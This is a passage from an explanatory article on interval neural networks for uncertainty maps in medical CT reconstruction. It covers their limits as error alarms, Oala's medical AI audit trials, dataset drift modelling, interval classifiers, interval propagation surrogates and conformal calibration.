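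This drop may not be the same size for interval networks. Zhao and colleagues tested scores based on disagreement between possible reconstructions, which miss errors that all the reconstructions repeat. They found that five separately trained reconstructions shared 89% of their squared error inside the object. Dropout can have the same problem, but an interval network trains on the actual errors and can learn where they recur. When Zhao and colleagues trained a predictor on actual errors, the correlation inside the object rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This supports the idea behind interval networks, but the published correlations for these networks cover whole slices, so they don't show how well the networks perform inside the body.

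Even inside the body, an uncertainty map may mostly trace edges. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that pixel-wise maps often show little more than lower uncertainty in smooth regions than near edges, and that it is unclear how they relate to a medical task such as deciding whether a tumour is present. In limited-angle CT, most errors do occur at edges, so a map of edges would correlate well with error without showing a radiologist which edges to distrust.

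### From a map to an alarm

Using the map as an alarm requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as suspicious. The developers did not set one, so they could not report how many errors the alarm would miss or how many correct pixels it would flag. The correlation does not determine these rates. For example, if an altered region covers 1% of a CT slice, it contains about 2,600 pixels. A correlation of 0.52 between that region and the flagged pixels could mean that the alarm finds every altered pixel but also flags about 6,800 normal ones, or that it flags no normal pixels but misses 73% of the altered ones.

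Later work on other methods includes explicit decision rules. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) constructs a set of images that are plausible given the measurements and rejects any reconstruction outside it. The accepted reconstructions were significantly closer to the true images. However, this rule accepts or rejects whole images, and a false detail that is invisible in the measurements could pass.

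The tests also need real lesions, because a dove has a sharp outline and resembles nothing in the body, while a tumour may differ only slightly from the tissue around it. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) shows thresholded maps for three abnormal brains, one healthy brain and three knees. In an overlay for one abnormal brain, the uncertain areas coincided with the diseased ones. These examples are too few to provide error rates, but the dove test should be followed by a test on real lesions like these. It would need many patients, since neighbouring slices of one patient are too similar to count as separate cases.

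The adversarial tests used an attacker who ignored the detector, so a detector's correlation with the error in these tests is weak evidence of its security. A more capable attacker would search for an input that spoils the reconstruction while keeping the intervals narrow. The same gradients that train an interval network could guide this search. The developers cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs to classifiers.

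Only a study with radiologists can show whether the maps improve diagnoses. As an example of the effort involved, eight readers assessed 120 cases at several scan speeds in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*. Their detection of significant cancers tended to decline at six times the normal speed, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.08). That study tested reconstructed images without uncertainty maps. For interval networks, readers would have to assess the same scans with and without the map, so that researchers could count the lesions it helped them find and the correct findings it led them to reject. All the results for interval networks above come from the developers' own experiments, which other groups would need to repeat on new scanners and patients before such a study made sense.

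## The method's place in Oala's view of reliability, and later work by others

Oala worked on interval networks while also helping to develop standards for testing medical AI. A 2020 abstract for CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health care, describes his doctoral research as aiming to understand the vulnerabilities of deep neural networks and find tests "to make these vulnerabilities visible". He mainly used uncertainty scores to do this. The abstract describes interval networks as a "modular alarm system" that maps likely errors while a reconstruction network is in use.

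### An alarm for a finished network

The alarm is modular, meaning that a user can add it to a finished network without retraining the network. In their workshop slides, Oala and colleagues say the alarm should be post hoc, efficient, easy to interpret and effective. They also mention a more basic motive, to learn what uncertainty can and cannot do in deep learning.

Kurt Willis and Oala favor post hoc methods in *Post-Hoc Domain Adaptation via Guided Data Homogenization* (2021) for a practical reason: changing a deployed model's parameters can jeopardize its existing safety certifications. Their paper is about adapting models to new kinds of data, so applying the argument to interval networks is an inference. An alarm that leaves the reconstruction unchanged would avoid the risk to existing certifications. A regulator might still have to assess the alarm, because a misleading map could lead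 a radiologist to dismiss a real finding.

Oala links failure detection to auditing on his research page. He writes that he and his collaborators combine uncertainty quantification, robustness and interpretability to detect failure modes, and that their mission is to develop "methods, standards and software for AI auditing". He adds that he co-chairs a group on assessment methods for this purpose. The group had more than 30 contributors and was part of the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, started in 2018.

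### The trial audits

The focus group wrote guidelines for assessing medical AI, which Oala, Fehr and colleagues tried out on three systems in *ML4H Auditing* (2020). To their knowledge, nobody had yet applied such a guideline to existing systems. One was a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. Another predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain volumes, age and gender, and the third sorted images of white blood cells to help diagnose leukemia. The 2021 article on interval networks cites this paper.

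An audit has four steps:

1. Transmit: the developers hand over the model and test data.
2. Understand: the test engineers study the system, using a questionnaire that the developers fill in about its intended use, data, evaluation and known limits.
3. Audit: the engineers and developers check the system for bias, interpretability and robustness.
4. Report: the engineers record the results in a standard template, with one sheet for the data, one for the model and one for the findings.

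Some of the most serious findings came from comparing the intended use with the data. The retinopathy developers wanted to detect the disease early, but the engineers objected that a model with only two classes, normal and diseased, did not detect early disease. The developers had even counted mild cases as free of retinopathy in training. The Alzheimer's team had left out the 1,472 of 2,254 people whose status was mild cognitive impairment or "other", and had not reported this in the questionnaire. The model's accuracy of 80.6% therefore applies only to telling healthy people from those with a clear diagnosis. An uncertainty score would probably not have revealed either problem, because a model can have low uncertainty even when the task it was trained on differs from its intended use.

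To test bias, the engineers compared error rates between groups of patients. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The Alzheimer's model missed 31% of cases in one data set and 15% in another, a ratio of about 2. For interpretability, they produced heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a decision. The heatmaps for the retinopathy network were so noisy that the network did not seem to focus on relevant structures such as arteries.

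The robustness tests most resemble the experiments with interval networks. The engineers altered the retina images with noise, blur, fog and other disturbances at three strengths, and calculated what share of the resulting error each disturbance caused. The share was 8% for a slight elastic distortion, 55% for changed brightness and 75% for Gaussian noise.

These percentages are safer to use as a ranking than as exact measurements. The published figures imply an average error of 0.91 under Gaussian noise, but random guessing would give about 0.5 because half the test images showed the disease. The error listed for unaltered images is 0.22, about twice what the reported accuracy of 89.5% implies. The engineers may have used a different error measure or different classes for this test.

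For the leukemia network, they applied 16 disturbances to 73 images. Its classifications mostly stayed the same, but some disturbances made it more confident in wrong answers. This would mislead a user who relied on the network's own confidence, so a separate alarm would be useful, but none of the audit's main results concerns one. Interval networks could not easily have provided it, since the workshop slides of July 2020 still listed classification as an open question.

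In a 2021 editorial, Oala, Murchison and colleagues called for a framework that combines auditing with quality control. A second round of audit trials started in August 2021, and the ITU document on that round extends the checks to clinical, regulatory and ethical requirements.

### From flagging errors to controlling images

Oala and Fehr's team also found realistic disturbances hard to produce. Simulated frost, for example, makes little sense in a blood sample, and the team had no way to imitate specific artifacts from sample handling. The guidelines also recommended checking data quality, but this required raw images, which the developers of the three systems could not supply.

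Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, worked directly with raw images. The audits may have prompted this work. This is an inference, but the two papers share four authors, and the code for the second appeared under the name of aiaudit, an auditing network that Oala co-organized.

The paper models how software turns a camera's sensor data into the finished picture. The software corrects the black level, fills in the colours, adjusts the white balance and colour, sharpens, removes noise and applies a brightness curve. Laboratories use different cameras and settings, so a classifier trained on one laboratory's images may perform worse on another's. The paper calls this change dataset drift. The team wrote the processing steps as formulas with adjustable parameters, so a computer can calculate how each setting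 affects the classifier.

A common robustness test adds noise to the finished picture instead. Oala and Aversa's team object that the result may be a picture no camera could produce. For example, one common brightness curve raises each raw value to the power 1/2.2. A raw error of 0.001 changes the finished value of a dark pixel by about 0.0055 if its raw value is 0.01, but that of a brighter pixel with a raw value of 0.5 by only 0.0007. Sensor noise is therefore much more visible in dark areas, whereas noise added to the finished picture is usually equally strong everywhere. The adversarial test of interval networks has a similar weakness, because it altered the first image z directly.

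The processing model has three uses:

- Drift synthesis produces realistic test images for cameras or settings that a laboratory has not tried.
- Drift forensics searches for settings at which the classifier fails, so that its developers can exclude them from the intended use.
- Drift optimization adjusts the processing so that the classifier learns better or faster.

The team collected 1,488 raw images from a microscope and a drone and processed each in twelve ways, which gave 17,856 finished images.

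Controlling how images are produced and raising an alarm about errors happen at different stages. Drift forensics can show a hospital before use that a certain white balance is unsafe, but it does not check the individual patient's result. An interval network checks that result pixel by pixel, but only after the scan, and it does not identify the cause of an error. Neither method replaces the other. A rare tumour can cause an error even if every camera setting is within its limits. The drift model also covers only the processing software, not the lens or the sensor, and it requires access to raw data.

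The step from models to data was already visible in the 2021 paper by Willis and Oala, which proposed changing new inputs to suit an existing model. dblp's bibliography page *Luis Oala*, last updated in April 2024, also listed him as the first of 38 authors of *DMLR: Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (2023) and a co-author of *Croissant* (2024), on a format for describing datasets. The page listed no dissertation, where Oala might have explained how interval networks led to this work, so the view that he moved from detecting errors to controlling their causes is an interpretation of his publications.

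### Interval networks for classification

Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024) addressed classification in *CreINNs*. They kept the ranges for weights and biases and the rules for passing them through a network. Their network gives each class a lower and an upper probability. They named the method after the credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that fit within these limits.

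They could not use the original training loss. In classification, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and they warn that intervals required to include these targets can collapse to single points. A classifier can fit the targets almost perfectly, and widening the intervals then increases the penalty without covering any more targets.

They also had to replace softmax, which usually turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores of three classes lie in [0, 1], [−1, 0] and [1, 3]. Applying softmax separately to the lower and upper ends gives the first class a lower bound of 0.24 and an upper bound of 0.11, which is impossible. The new version compares each end of a class's range with the midpoints of the other ranges. It gives the first class the interval [0.11, 0.25] and the third [0.55, 0.90].

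To classify an image, the method moves the same fraction of the way up each interval, choosing the fraction so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training then improves this single prediction. Wang and colleagues also adapted batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling values inside a network, to keep intervals from growing out of control. How to do this was another open question on Oala's slides. But they train their network from scratch, so their method does not add failure detection to an existing one.

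They tested whether the scores could separate familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training. An ensemble of five interval networks gave a house number a higher total uncertainty than a familiar photograph about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. With epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to capture the model's lack of knowledge, these two ensembles were nearly equal at 79% and 78%, and an ensemble using a Bayesian method reached 85%.

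A test on chest X-rays for pneumonia is more relevant to Oala's method, because with two classes the epistemic score is the width of the interval. Wang and colleagues set aside the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all possible cut-offs. Sorting by width gave 0.916. Random sorting would have given about 0.88, so the width was informative, but the uncertainty score of an ordinary network did better, at 0.950.

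The calculation also took longer than the theoretical factor of 2 that Oala and colleagues had given, with one interval network taking 4.56 times as long as an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues explain that their program carries out four times as many instructions and uses custom layers that they had not optimized. The interval network was still far faster than two of the Bayesian networks they tested, which took 120 and 133 times as long as an ordinary network.

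### Interval arithmetic on harder problems

*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) is an engineering comparison that shows where interval networks become unreliable. It uses these networks to predict the range of a physical result, such as a pressure, when the input is known only within limits. The networks use the same interval arithmetic as Oala's but learn from examples in which the correct output is itself an interval.

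On a simple curve with 50 training examples, the interval network predicted the bounds more accurately than the six other methods. It did worse on a two-dimensional problem of flow through porous material. With 750 examples, its intervals covered 72% of the true ranges on average, while an ordinary network with separate outputs for the two bounds covered 80% with intervals of similar width.

Faza and colleagues got their worst results when they had to construct the training intervals from single values, as engineers usually would. On a one-dimensional differential equation, some training runs failed. With 50 examples, the intervals from the successful runs averaged more than 1,100 times the correct width. They attribute this to the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, which inflates the bounds.

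These failures do not carry over directly to CT. Penalizing wide intervals and restricting ranges to the last twelve layers helped Oala and colleagues prevent such growth. The comparison suggests that these restrictions are important, and that extending the ranges to a whole network would probably make training less stable.

### Setting interval widths from held-out data

Conformal calibration corrects the intervals after training. It takes cases not used in training and measures how far each true value falls outside its interval. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 distances and widens all future intervals by the 90th smallest. If a new case is of the same kind as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its true value has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the widened interval. This guarantee holds however well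 or badly the network was trained.

Conformal methods require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. A new scanner or an unusual disease can break this condition. The first preprint on interval networks set conformal methods aside because exchangeability rarely holds in practice. But the developers' own coverage bound has a similar requirement, so this is a weak reason to prefer it.

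For CT, a more practical obstacle is the small number of patients, because calibration should treat each patient rather than each slice as one case. The developers could, for example, find the margin that covers 95% of each patient's pixels and then apply the ranking to these margins. A 90% guarantee for a new patient would require at least nine calibration patients, but the CT experiment had only ten patients in total.

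Calibration also does little for error detection. Widening every interval by the same amount adds a constant to every uncertainty score, so the pixels' ranking by uncertainty and the correlation with the error stay the same. Calibration would, however, make the meaning of the bounds more dependable.

Imaging researchers have applied the method to medical decisions as well as to pixels. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates an interval for the output of a diagnostic classifier so that, with a chosen probability, it contains the output the classifier would have given on the true image. A wide interval means that the missing measurements could change the diagnosis, and the scanner can collect more data until the interval is narrow enough.

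Faza, Hallez and Moens (2026), in *Trustworthy direct interval propagation via conformal prediction in neural network surrogates*, combined calibration with networks that predict intervals. Calibration made coverage significantly more reliable, and the intervals stayed narrow enough to be practical. It also worked with approximate interval data, as long as the approximation error was limited. Their benchmarks were formulas and differential equations, which are easier to sample repeatedly than patients.
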